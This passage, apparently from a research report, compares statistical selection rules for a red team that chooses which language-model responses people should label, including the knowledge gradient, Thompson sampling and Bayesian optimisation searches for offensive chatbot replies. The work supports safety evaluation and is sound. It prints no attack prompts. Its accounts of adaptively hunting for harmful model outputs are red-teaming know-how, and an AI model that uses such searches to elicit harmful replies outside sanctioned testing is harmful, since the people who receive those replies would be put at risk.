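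(known scores + predicted scores for the rest + (new score − its prediction) / probability) / n

The last term corrects the predictions. It uses only the randomly chosen question, but dividing by that question's probability of selection makes the term equal, on average, to the total error in all the predictions, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor. Tolochinsky and colleagues also multiply the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, which falls towards zero when the predictions prove uninformative.

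The experiments tested the method on about 2,200 models in each of two sets of benchmark questions. To identify the best model 95% of the time, it needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the same algorithm without predictions. A version that treated the predictions as true scores, without correcting them, did worst at every budget, worse even than the algorithm without predictions.

A red team could use the judge's scores as predictions, count the responses labelled under KG as known, and use the 40 random labels to correct the scores for the rest. With the 40 random verdicts alone, the standard error for a harm rate of 3.66% is about 3.0 percentage points. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the human verdicts, the error falls to about 1.8 points with the best weight on those scores. The margin is still wide, but it no longer depends on which responses KG selected.

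### The winner's score

The selected response's estimated score also tends to be too high, because the response with the highest estimate is often one whose ratings were high by chance.

If the starting beliefs are right, the updating rule already accounts for this. Wang and Powell state in a lemma that the winner's belief mean equals its true harm on average, whatever rule chose the labels. But that average is over pools drawn from the evaluator's assumed prior. If the prior is too wide, the evaluator will treat too much of the noise as real harm.

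Suppose the team rates 200 responses once each. The responses' true harms have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the raters are again as inconsistent as the psychiatrists. On average, the response with the highest rating looks like this.

| How the team estimates the winner's harm | Estimate | True harm |
|---|---|---|
| Belief mean, with the correct standard deviation of 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
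| Belief mean, with an assumed standard deviation of 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| The rating itself | 9.4 | 4.2 |

All three teams select the same response, so the error doesn't harm this search. It matters when the team reports how bad the response is or decides whether more labels are worth buying. A developer who reads "9.4" would expect a response close to the worst imaginable, but most raters would consider it fairly mild.

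The most reliable fix is to hold back some labels, have new people rate the winner after the search ends, and report the average of only the new ratings. This average is not inflated, because the new ratings played no part in the selection. Ten of them would give a standard error of about 0.66 points in this example and use 5% of the budget.

### Error bars for small samples

Evaluators usually describe the uncertainty in a harm rate with a normal approximation. If a share p of n randomly chosen responses is labeled harmful, the standard 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations has a nearly normal distribution.

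Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how often such intervals contain the true rate. For each of 100 true rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained the true rate less often than their nominal level.

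The problem is most obvious when harm is rare. If one of 40 random responses is harmful, the standard interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, although a rate can't be negative. If none is harmful, the interval runs from zero to zero, as if the team were certain that the rate is zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval,

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

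The other interval is the middle 95% of the evaluator's Beta belief, which starts at Beta(1,1) and is updated on all the verdicts. For one harmful response in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 12.9% and the Beta interval from 0.6% to 12.9%. The harmful rate could therefore plausibly be almost twice as high as the standard interval's upper limit.

The simulations drew the true rates evenly, though harm rates are not typically spread that way. Bowyer and colleagues also tried distributions in which models mostly do well or mostly do badly. The coverage of the Beta intervals was generally at least as good as that of the standard intervals, and often better.

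Both replacements assume that the labels are independent. Four ratings each of ten responses carry less information about the pool than single ratings of forty different responses. Responses that share an attack method also carry less information than unrelated ones. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions and found that a standard correction for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

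### When nobody finds a harmful response

Even if a search ends with 200 safe verdicts, all correct and all on randomly chosen responses, the pool could still contain many harmful ones. If a share p of the pool is harmful, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains no harmful responses is about (1 − p)^200. This is 5% when p is 1.5%, so the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is 1.5%, or roughly 150 of the 10,000 responses.

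The calculation does not apply to labels on responses that KG selected. KG may never select a type of response that the judge underrates, and safe verdicts on other types are not evidence about that one. A team that reserved 40 labels for random selection can use only those 40, which give an upper limit of 7.2%, or about 720 responses. If it divided them evenly among twenty types of harm, each type has two safe verdicts, and the upper limit for any one type is 78%.

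The team should therefore report an upper limit on the harm rate and the number of random labels behind it, instead of writing that it found no harmful responses. It can also choose the limit first and calculate how many labels it needs. If every response is labeled safe, showing that the harm rate is below 1% takes about 300 random labels, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Even a very low rate may not reassure a team that fears one catastrophic response. If the pool contains exactly one, and neither the judge nor any similar response helps the team find it, the team has to label 9,500 of the 10,000 responses to have a 95% chance of reading it.

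## Which other selection rules could do better than both?

Uncertainty sampling doesn't take into account how harmful a candidate looks, and the knowledge gradient (KG) measures only the benefit of the next label. Several other rules address the same problem, and four are easy to try on candidates A to D. The belief means are again 7, 6.5, 4 and 6, the standard deviations are 0.5, 1, 2 and 1.5, and the noise variance is 1.

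| Candidate | KG value | Expected improvement | Interval estimation (multiple of 2) | OCBA's long-run share | Chance of the next label under top-two Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.199 | 8.0 | 45% | 40% |
| B | 0.100 | 0.198 | 8.5 | 43% | 29% |
| C | 0.035 | 0.059 | 8.0 | 1% | 6% |
| D | 0.150 | 0.227 | 9.0 | 11% | 25% |

Expected improvement and interval estimation both select D for labeling next, as KG does. OCBA selects B, and top-two Thompson sampling selects at random, most often A.

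### Expected improvement

Expected improvement (EI) is a popular rule in Bayesian optimisation. The evaluator takes the highest belief mean in the pool, M, as a target and calculates how far each candidate's true harm should exceed it on average, counting any shortfall as zero:

z = (μ − M) / σ

EI value = σ × (zΦ(z) + φ(z))

This is KG's formula with σ in place of s. For a trailing candidate, EI is the gain from learning its true harm exactly, while KG is the gain from one noisy label. If ratings of D were four times as spread out, KG would choose B instead, but EI would still choose D.

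If labels are noiseless and beliefs are independent, s equals σ, and KG and EI assign the same value to labeling any trailing candidate. They can still differ on the leader, A. KG compares A with the runner-up and values a label on it at 0.042, while EI compares A with A's own mean and gives 0.199. This difference disappears if the leader already has a noiseless label, because no uncertainty about it remains.

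With noisy labels, EI's treatment of the leader is a serious flaw. After the rating of 9 raises D's mean to 8.08, D's EI is 0.332 and the next highest, B's, is 0.025. If D's mean stayed at 8.08, EI would choose D about 260 more times before choosing B, and the red team has only 200 labels.

*Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (Qin, Klabjan and Russo, 2017) shows the effect of this flaw in a simulation with five candidates whose true values were 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1. EI needed 238.5 measurements on average before one candidate had a 95% chance of being the best, while the paper's modified rule needed 14.6. The modified rule measures EI's choice half the time and otherwise measures the candidate with the largest expected improvement over that choice, allowing for uncertainty about both. For A to D, it would give the next label to D or A with equal probability.

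### Interval estimation

Interval estimation labels the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound:

score = μ + kσ

The best multiple k depends on the problem. In one of their 2016 tests, Wang and Powell found that 0.969 worked best for a budget of 400 measurements. With that multiple, A would score 7.48, B 7.47 and D 7.45, so the evaluator would label A, the candidate whose label is the least valuable.

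Interval estimation also lacks KG's guarantee of eventually finding the worst candidate, as the example shows. With a multiple of 2, D's score after its label of 9 is 9.74. If its mean stays at 8.08, D gets 21 more labels before its score drops below B's 8.5. A and C both score 8.0, which is below D's mean alone, so while that mean holds, neither gets a label however large the budget, even though C might be the worst response in the pool. KG would have labelled C straight after D's 9.

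### Optimal computing budget allocation

Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) starts from the shares of the budget that each candidate should end up with. Write λᵢ for candidate i's noise variance, gapᵢ for the distance between its mean and the leader's, and Nᵢ for its number of labels. Then

Nᵢ is proportional to λᵢ / gapᵢ², for every candidate except the leader

N of the leader = √(λ of the leader × sum of Nᵢ²/λᵢ over the others)

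The evaluator estimates the gaps, calculates the target shares, gives the next label to the candidate furthest below its target, and repeats.

B, C and D trail A by 0.5, 3 and 1 points, so A, B, C and D should get labels in the ratio 4.1:4:0.11:1. The starting beliefs are worth 4 labels for A, 1 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.44 for D. If these count as labels already given, B is furthest below its target and gets the next label.

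According to *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures* (Li, Gao and Shi, 2022), the exact version of this allocation minimises the probability of a wrong selection and the expected opportunity cost as the budget grows without limit. OCBA simplifies it by assuming the leader gets far more labels than any other candidate.

The best allocation can reverse when the budget is small. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation*, searched for the best fixed way to split samples among three candidates. The other two candidates were 1 and 2 points behind the best, and the noise had a standard deviation of 6. With 500 samples, the best candidate should get 44% of them and the worst 17%. With 20 samples, the best should get 10% and the worst 55%.

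OCBA's formula gives the worst of the three candidates 11% of the samples, whatever the budget. With 20 samples, that candidate gets about two, so its average is very unreliable and is often the highest by luck. The chance of selecting the best candidate is then about 47%, compared with 52% under an equal split. With 500 samples, the chance is 94.9% with OCBA and 93.5% with an equal split.

Sequential OCBA, which recalculates the shares after every sample, did better than equal allocation in most of Cao and colleagues' simulations. In a test with 50 candidates and 200 samples, it selected the best candidate 36% of the time, compared with 28% for equal allocation and 43% for a rule that looks one sample ahead. With 5,000 samples, OCBA reached 95%, equal allocation 73% and the one-step rule 96%, while two versions of OCBA that account for the total number of samples reached 97%. Every method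 used its first 150 samples to measure each candidate three times, which would be impractical for a red team with 10,000 responses.

### Top-two Thompson sampling

Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposed a rule that needs no formula for the value of a label:

1. Draw a random true harm for every candidate from the evaluator's beliefs, and note which candidate has the highest.
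2. With probability one half, label that candidate.
3. Otherwise, draw again until a different candidate comes out highest, and label that one.

The chance that a candidate comes out highest in a draw is the probability, under the current beliefs, that it is the worst in the pool. For A to D these probabilities are 48%, 26%, 5% and 21%. If αᵢ is the probability for candidate i, its chance of getting the next label is

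αᵢ × (1/2 + 1/2 × sum of αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) over the other candidates)

which gives the last column of the table. The redraw prevents the rule from spending nearly everything on the leader once it is fairly sure of it. Without that step, the method is ordinary Thompson sampling. In a test with five candidates and yes-or-no measurements, Thompson sampling needed over 250% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 99% confidence. The top-two version also needed fewer than half as many as equal allocation.

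Russo then compared top-two Thompson sampling with OCBA in 14 settings of 5 to 15 candidates. OCBA had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated its shares from the true means. It still needed at least 19% more measurements than top-two Thompson sampling to reach 99% confidence in every setting, and over three times as many in the worst one. Russo suggests that fixed shares don't change in response to surprising results, whereas random draws reflect everything the evaluator has learned so far.

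The probability of one half in the second step is adjustable, but using the best value for each setting saved at most 15% of the measurements. The theory also doesn't require normally distributed ratings. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for measurements with fixed upper and lower limits, such as scores from 0 to 10. These guarantees assume that the evaluator continues until reaching a chosen confidence, so they don't cover a team that must stop at 200 labels.

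In a large pool without useful starting beliefs, top-two Thompson sampling has the same difficulty as KG. In the earlier pool of 10,000 responses with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, one response has risen to 7. The highest random draw among the other 9,999 will be about 10.7, so the rule nearly always labels a random unread response.

### KG's long-run division of labels

With enough labels, KG gives too many of them to candidates that are clearly not the most harmful. *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* shows that, in the long run and with equal noise, KG divides labels among the less harmful candidates in inverse proportion to their gap from the most harmful one. The allocation that minimises error uses roughly the inverse square of the gap. If two candidates have gaps of 1 and 3, KG gives the closer one 3 times as many labels as the other, when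 it should get about 9 times as many.

The allocations differ in what they keep equal across the inferior candidates. Once a candidate has n labels, one more moves its mean by about √λ/n. KG compares this movement with the gap, so it keeps n × gap roughly equal. But the chance of mistaking a candidate for the best depends on how the gap compares with the error in the candidate's average, √(λ/n), so the evaluator must keep n × gap² equal to make those chances equal.

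With only the best candidate and the two others in the pool, KG eventually needs about 13% more labels than the ideal allocation to reach the same very low error rate. In a pool of 100, with one runner-up a point behind and 98 candidates three points behind, KG needs about four and a half times as many labels as the ideal allocation, because most of its labels go to the 98. Uncertainty sampling by variance would need about thirteen times as many as the ideal.

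A red team with 200 labels is unlikely to notice the difference between the two ratios. If it has eight labels for the candidates with gaps of 1 and 3, KG's ratio gives six to the first and two to the second, while the better ratio gives them about seven and one. Both ratios also assume that the evaluator has already estimated the gaps well, but most of the red team's responses will never get a label.

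Qin and colleagues' experiments support this. They counted the measurements needed to reach 99.99% confidence in three problems with five candidates each. KG needed between 76 and 87 on average, about 20% more than top-two Thompson sampling with its best setting. But KG needed fewer than a method that was given the ideal long-run proportions and followed them from the start, which took between 78 and 97.

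Li and colleagues proved that three other rules that look only one label ahead converge to the ideal proportions, so looking one label ahead does not by itself produce the wrong ones. Each rule estimates the chance of a wrong selection, or the loss from one, and labels the candidate for which one more label would reduce that estimate most. Unlike KG, these rules calculate the reduction as if the label would narrow the belief about that candidate without moving its mean.

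EI has the opposite problem to KG. It divides labels among the inferior candidates much as OCBA does, and *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (2025) shows that this also holds when the evaluator has to estimate the noise. But EI labels the leader so often that the inferior candidates' combined share of the labels shrinks towards zero.

### No best rule in the 2016 comparison

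Wang and Powell's conclusion that no policy is best for every class of problem comes from a comparison of six policies, none of which was best by every measure either. They tested KG, interval estimation and four others:

- UCB-E, which adds a bonus of √(α/n) to the average of a candidate with n measurements
- successive rejects, which works in phases and drops the candidate with the lowest average after each
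- equal allocation
- pure exploitation, which always measures the candidate with the highest average

One test problem had 100 alternatives and resembled choosing how much stock to order when demand is unknown. The value rises with the quantity ordered up to a peak, then falls. The other was the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test function of two variables, with added noise and 169 alternatives. The budget was five measurements per alternative, and each policy ran 1,000 times. The measures of performance were the average opportunity cost, the probability of selecting the best alternative, and how often each policy had the lowest opportunity cost of the six.

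Interval estimation and UCB-E had the advantage of being tuned for each problem. A red team could do this only with a simulated pool that resembles its own, and a multiple tuned on the wrong pool might be worse than none. UCB-E and successive rejects must measure every alternative at least once, which rules them out when there are 10,000 responses and only 200 labels. KG, interval estimation and top-two Thompson sampling can start from an automated judge's scores instead.

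Of these three, KG best fits a search for the single worst response, because it needs no tuning and is designed to reduce opportunity cost directly. Top-two Thompson sampling is a good alternative if the team can collect several labels for each serious contender and wants to be confident about which is worst. The experiments that support it used small pools and measured confidence, so they don't show that it would find a very harmful response sooner among thousands.

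### Finding many harmful responses

A team that wants a long list of harmful responses should use active search. When beliefs are independent, this means labelling candidates from most to least likely to be harmful. With the harmful/safe boundary at 5, the order is A, B, D, C, even though A has the lowest KG value. Looking ahead helps only when one verdict changes the probabilities of other responses, as with the linked pair in the example from Garnett and colleagues.

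How far ahead the evaluator looks can matter a great deal. Suppose ten labels remain. Twenty responses share a template and are either all harmful, with probability 10%, or all safe. There are also many unrelated responses, each harmful with probability 20%. Labelling only unrelated responses finds 10 × 0.2 = 2 harmful ones on average. The alternative is to test one template response, continue with the template if it is harmful, and otherwise switch to the unrelated responses. This finds

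0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 9 × 0.2 = 2.62

A rule that looks only two labels ahead would never try the template, because the expected number of harmful responses found is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 when starting with the template and 0.40 when labeling two unrelated responses.

Planning the whole budget exactly is impractical in a large pool, but an approximation takes little compute. For each possible next label, the evaluator assumes that all remaining labels will then go in one batch to the responses that look most likely to be harmful. In this example, the approximation gives the template its full 2.62. Active search would still be a poor way to find the single worst response, because it counts all harmful responses equally.

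### Finding the worst response a prompt can produce

The team also needs a different rule if it wants the single worst response and each prompt produces a new response every time. Only the highest result counts in this problem, which is called an *extreme-value bandit*, but KG, OCBA and top-two Thompson sampling, applied to prompts, all look for the prompt with the highest average harm.

Suppose the harm of two prompts' responses is normally distributed. The first prompt's responses have a mean harm of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The average harm of each prompt's worst response then depends on how many responses we sample.

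| Samples from one prompt | Steady prompt | Erratic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 8.1 |

The steady prompt is better for a handful of samples, and the erratic one is better beyond about thirty.

A one-step rule for this problem can reuse the EI formula, with M as the harm of the worst response found so far, μ as the prompt's average harm, and σ as the spread of harm across its responses. When M is 6.5, the next sample is expected to raise it by 0.042 points if it comes from the steady prompt and 0.030 if it comes from the erratic one. When M reaches 7, each prompt has a 2.3% chance of beating it, but the erratic one would beat it by three times as much on average. The expected gains are then 0.004 and 0.013, so the rule switches to the erratic prompt.

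The evaluator has to estimate each prompt's upper tail, and a few samples give little information about it. A normal curve can also fit badly when a prompt produces hundreds of refusals and then one detailed harmful answer. A team that suspects some prompts behave this way should keep sampling some of the prompts whose first responses are all harmless.

Ratings are also noisy, so the highest of many single ratings may be high more because the rater was severe than because the response was harmful. If the team stores the responses as separate candidates, it can use KG to choose which ones people should rate again.

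## What has been measured on language-model outputs?

No published study appears to have compared the knowledge gradient (KG), or any other rule based on the value of information, with uncertainty sampling on human safety labels. Researchers have tried KG on language-model prompts, uncertainty sampling on human labels of hate speech, and several adaptive searches for harmful replies. In each case the goal, the labels or the baseline differs from what the red team would need.

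### The knowledge gradient with thirty evaluations

Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025), in *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering*, used KG to find the prompt that makes GPT-3.5 most accurate on a given task, such as naming the larger of two animals. They described each prompt by five features, including its template, worked examples and tone. They could evaluate only 30 of the 27,360 possible prompts. Each evaluation scored a prompt on up to 100 questions with known answers, so no human rater took part.

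The statistical model gives each option a weight, so a score for one prompt changes the estimates for every prompt that shares an option with it. The knowledge gradient calculation is the one for correlated beliefs, but it uses Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution because the noise is unknown. The table gives average accuracy on new questions across 13 difficult tasks, with 20 runs each. EvoPrompt and TRIPLE are existing methods for improving or selecting prompts.

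| Evaluations | KG | Thompson sampling | Always the highest prediction | EvoPrompt | TRIPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.549 | 0.563 | 0.533 |
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.576 | 0.578 | 0.556 |
| 30 | 0.628 | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.561 |

The knowledge gradient came first at every budget. Based on the reported spread between runs, its lead over Thompson sampling was only a little more than one standard error after ten evaluations, which could be due to chance, but nearly five after thirty.

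There was only one evaluation for every 912 prompts, whereas the red team had one label for every 50 responses. KG could work with so few evaluations because the 27,360 prompts are combinations of just 54 options. Model responses can't be broken down this way, so an evaluator would have to rely on embeddings or a judge's scores instead. The measurements were also far more precise than human ratings. A score averaged over 100 questions has a standard error of at most five percentage points, whereas most of the variation in a single psychiatrist's severity rating was noise.

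KG's gain over Thompson sampling was larger on tasks where accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt (correlation 0.89). On two of the easier tasks, always taking the highest prediction did slightly better than KG. The experiment supports KG as a practical method for small budgets, but it did not test uncertainty sampling, so it does not show which of the two rules is better.

### Uncertainty sampling on human labels

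The best recent evidence on uncertainty sampling with human labels of harmful text comes from comments that people wrote on TikTok. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected 277,902 German comments from the accounts of six political parties and used a language model to keep the 25,974 that mentioned immigration. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these as hostile to immigrants or not. The aim was to train a classifier, which started with 30 labelled comments and received 50 more in each of ten rounds.

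The study compared four selection strategies with random choice. Entropy sampling is a form of uncertainty sampling that, with two classes, selects the comments whose predicted probabilities are closest to one half. BALD, also an uncertainty method, selects comments whose labels should reveal the most about the classifier's parameters. Core-Set and BADGE are designed to cover the variety of comments in the pool.

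None of the four methods reliably beat random choice. Entropy sampling came closest, with the best average performance over the ten rounds in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and label source. Its leads over random choice were small, ranging from 0.002 to 0.026 across four classifiers after 530 human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When GPT-5.2 supplied the labels, entropy sampling beat random choice with two classifiers, tied with one and trailed by 0.026 with the fourth.

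Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to the filtering. About 22% of the filtered comments were hostile, so a random sample contained plenty of examples. Lewis and Gale's subjects were far rarer, and uncertainty sampling easily beat random choice there. In the earlier test of four judges, a similar share of the flagged responses was harmful, so a red team that sends people only the responses a judge has flagged may be in the same position as the TikTok study.

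Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on many cheap labels from a language model than on a few carefully chosen human labels. One of them scored 0.703 with 530 human labels, which cost $44, and 0.771 with GPT-5.2's labels for the whole filtered pool, which cost $28. This result doesn't carry over to the red team, which is looking for the response that people would rate worst, because the model's labels had errors of their own. Every version of the language-model labelling flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points.

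Classifiers trained on such labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human training labels, classifiers made between 2% and 14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Uncertainty sampling that picks the comments with scores closest to one half would not send these errors to a person until it ran out of less certain comments, so a team would still need its reserve of random labels to catch them.

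Huang and colleagues wanted to estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with people's safety verdicts. They compared random choice with a rule that picks the item that most reduces the variance of the estimated average. The rule's choices, like those of uncertainty sampling by variance, don't depend on the verdicts received so far.

The experiments used four sets of safety labels, three ways of modelling the similarity between items, and a labelling budget of 1% of each set. Choosing by variance gave a smaller error than random choice in five of these twelve comparisons and a larger one in seven. The variance rule did worst on DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, where 1% is three or four conversations. Its average error there, with embeddings tuned on earlier evaluations, was 0.253, compared with 0.078 for random choice. The rule did much better with scores from other models,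 cutting the error on a set of AI-generated images from 0.020 to 0.002.

A variance rule depends on the accuracy of the covariances it uses, and a handful of labels is too few to correct them. The results are also weak evidence about finding the worst item, because the goal was to estimate an average.

### Adaptive searches for harmful replies

Searches for harmful replies are closer to the red team's goal, but most have used automated scoring. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) had pools of up to a million prompts and could send 20,000 of them to a chatbot. A classifier scored each reply from −1 to 1, and scores above zero counted as offensive. They fitted a Gaussian process to the scores so far, using text embeddings, and chose the next prompts by expected improvement, with a penalty for prompts similar to those that had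 already drawn offensive replies.

The table shows the share of the 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B that produced an offensive reply. Before sending a prompt, two of the methods could also use an easily computed classifier score for the prompt itself.

| Pool of prompts | Random | Bayesian optimisation | Highest prompt scores | Bayesian optimisation with prompt scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
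| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

Bayesian optimisation found between two and thirteen times as many offensive replies as random search. But taking the prompts with the highest easily computed scores did about as well as Bayesian optimisation, or better, on four of the five pools. Adding Bayesian optimisation to those scores helped a good deal on the two model-written pools and hardly at all on the other three.

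Ranking prompts by score was unreliable in another experiment, in which Lee and colleagues had GPT-3 continue a set of prompts. With 10,000 queries, random search got toxic continuations 34.1% of the time, while choosing the highest-scoring prompts got them only 24.0% of the time. Bayesian optimisation reached 50.6% without the prompt scores and 59.1% with them. An evaluator who adapts to the results can therefore recover from a poor initial ranking, unlike one who follows a fixed list.

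For the largest pool, Lee and colleagues queried 2% of the prompts, the same share as the red team's 200 labels for 10,000 responses. Those 20,000 queries still gave them a hundred times as many scores from which to learn where the offensive replies were. They suggest asking human annotators for a limited number of scores, but leave this to future work.

They also changed expected improvement to find many offensive replies. They cap past scores at zero, the boundary for an offensive reply, before setting the target that a new prompt must beat. Leaving aside the penalty for similarity, if the search has already found a reply scoring 0.9, a prompt with a predicted score of 0.5 still counts as a predicted improvement, because improvement is measured from 0. Under the usual rule, that prompt would have to beat 0.9. The cap is sensible for building a long and varied list, but it means the search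 no longer has to look for a reply worse than the worst so far.

Later work still lets each result guide the next test. *CART* (2026) reports that an adaptive process found more failures, and a higher average risk, than replaying a fixed set of tests, for every model that had a baseline for comparison. The difference was greatest for agents, which can fail through a tool call as well as through their final answer. The adaptive process also produces new tests as it runs, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing tests well rather than from having more tests to choose from.

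Huang and colleagues' rule for finding failures keeps only the items whose mean predicted harm plus β standard deviations reaches a failure threshold, then picks the most uncertain of them. With candidates A to D and a threshold of 5, a β of 0 excludes C, whose mean is 4, and the rule picks D, as KG does. If β is 1, C qualifies with a score of 6 and the rule picks it, as uncertainty sampling would. In their failure-discovery experiments on reasoning questions, the full method, which also writes new questions, found failures about two to five times as often as other methods that generate questions with a language model.

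*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a red team that wants to find the query most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour. The team must choose between two sources of queries, one of which takes 10 to 100 times as much computing per query as the other. The same amount of computing might produce 50,000 queries from one source or 5,000 from the other. To choose, the team uses a first sample of between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query each source would yield.

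The evaluation of these forecasts measures the share that are correct, both overall and among cases where one source's worst query is more than 100 times as risky as the other's. Like opportunity cost, this separates serious mistakes from trivial ones. But the method allocates computing between sources, so it does not help choose which response a person should read next.

### Failures that five samples did not reveal

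Broadwater and Broadwater asked which prompts to test further when a first round of testing finds no failures. After five responses per prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B had not failed on 4,923 of their 5,694 prompts, and Gemma 3n E4B had not failed on 5,610. Of these prompts, 790 for Qwen and 214 for Gemma were hidden failures, meaning that they produced at least one failure in the separate run of 150 responses per prompt.

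Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the results of the first five responses to predict the hidden failures, using embeddings and simple text features such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a version of the model trained without any prompts of the same intent, then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures (25.4%) for Qwen and 40 of the 214 (18.7%) for Gemma. A random 10% of these prompts would contain 10% of the hidden failures on average.

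A team following this ranking would test about two and a half prompts for each hidden failure it found in Qwen, compared with six if it picked prompts at random. For Gemma it would test 14 instead of 26. The next table compares the model with simpler rankings. Each figure is the number of hidden failures in the top 10% of a ranking, divided by the number expected at random.

| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
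|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 most similar prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings and text | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Main model on embeddings and text | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Main model on all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well as the main model. For Qwen, both similarity rankings fall within the main model's 95% interval of 2.30 to 2.81. This supports the use of correlated beliefs, because an evaluator can learn something about similar prompts from a failure on one. The evidence was weaker on a smaller benchmark. When the language model had no safety instructions, the top 28 of 277 prompts contained three of the 21 hidden failures, compared with about two expected by chance.

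An automated judge labeled the failures in both runs. One of the two researchers rated 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80%. Of 100 responses that the judge had labeled safe and coherent, the researcher rated 19 as failures.

Errors in the other direction, where the judge flags a safe response, could matter more for the count of hidden failures, because one flagged response in 150 is enough for a prompt to be counted. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 4,000 at random, about 3.7% of prompts with only safe responses would appear to have a hidden failure, which is close to Gemma's figure of 3.8%. A check of 200 responses cannot rule out an error rate that low. But random errors alone would not explain why the ranking worked, so the hidden failures must include either real ones or mistakes that the judge tends to make on particular kinds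 of prompt.

People could not have labelled the second run on any ordinary budget. Following up only the top 10% of Qwen's prompts, with 150 responses each, produces about 74,000 responses. A red team could use a judge to screen them and have people label only the ones it flags.

The ranking uses predicted risk and does not calculate the value of information. This suits the goal of finding many failing prompts, as in active search, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about uncertainty sampling. If every prompt's predicted chance of failure is below one half, as is likely for most prompts in this group, the prompt most likely to fail is also the one whose chance is closest to one half. Uncertainty sampling by that measure would therefore produce the same ranking. The rankings would differ only in a group where some prompts fail more often than not.

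Every failure counts the same, as in active search, so the top 10% could contain a quarter of the hidden failures but not the worst of them.

### Choosing the best model with few labels

Choosing the best language model for a task is the closest match to the red team's statistical problem. The alternatives are models instead of responses, and a label is the correct answer to one question. That answer can be used to score every model at once, so each label is far more informative than a rating of one response.

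*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes Select-LLM, which requests annotations for the questions that should help most in identifying the best model. For each question, it adds up the disagreement between every pair of models, weighting each pair by the current probabilities that its two members are the best. It then chooses the question with the highest total.

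Suppose models 1 and 2 each have a 45% chance of being the best and model 3 has 10%. On one question, model 3 gives a different answer from the other two, and on a second question, model 2 does. The weighted totals are 0.18 for the first question and 0.495 for the second, because only the second separates the two leading models. A rule that only measured disagreement would treat the questions alike, since both split the models two against one. KG also gives more weight to information about the leaders, but Select-LLM scores a label by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is best, regardless of how large the differences between the models are.

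Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets and 156 models, using existing benchmark answers as labels. To identify the best model every time, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method on each dataset. The most frequent runner-up was Min Agreement, a form of uncertainty sampling that chooses the question on which the models agree least.

Min Agreement, a form of uncertainty sampling, was ahead of Select-LLM at first on six of the 23 datasets, for up to 16% of the budget, which would be 80 labels in a pool of 500 questions. At the start, Select-LLM treats every model as equally likely to be the best, so like Min Agreement it selects questions on which the models disagree in general. It can concentrate on the leading models only after some labels have come in.

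The size of the mistakes matters more to a red team. Durmazkeser and colleagues report how far the chosen model's score fell below the best model's in a run worse than 95% of the others. When Select-LLM was identifying the best model 70% of the time, it had the smallest such gap, or tied for it, on only 10 datasets. Min Agreement had the smallest, or tied, on nine of the other 13. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions, Select-LLM's gap was 14.4%, while every other method, including random choice, stayed between 2.0% and 2.6%. These results show the conflict between the probability of correct selection and opportunity cost in real data. Select-LLM aims for a high probability of correct selection, and with few labels this sometimes leads to a higher opportunity cost.

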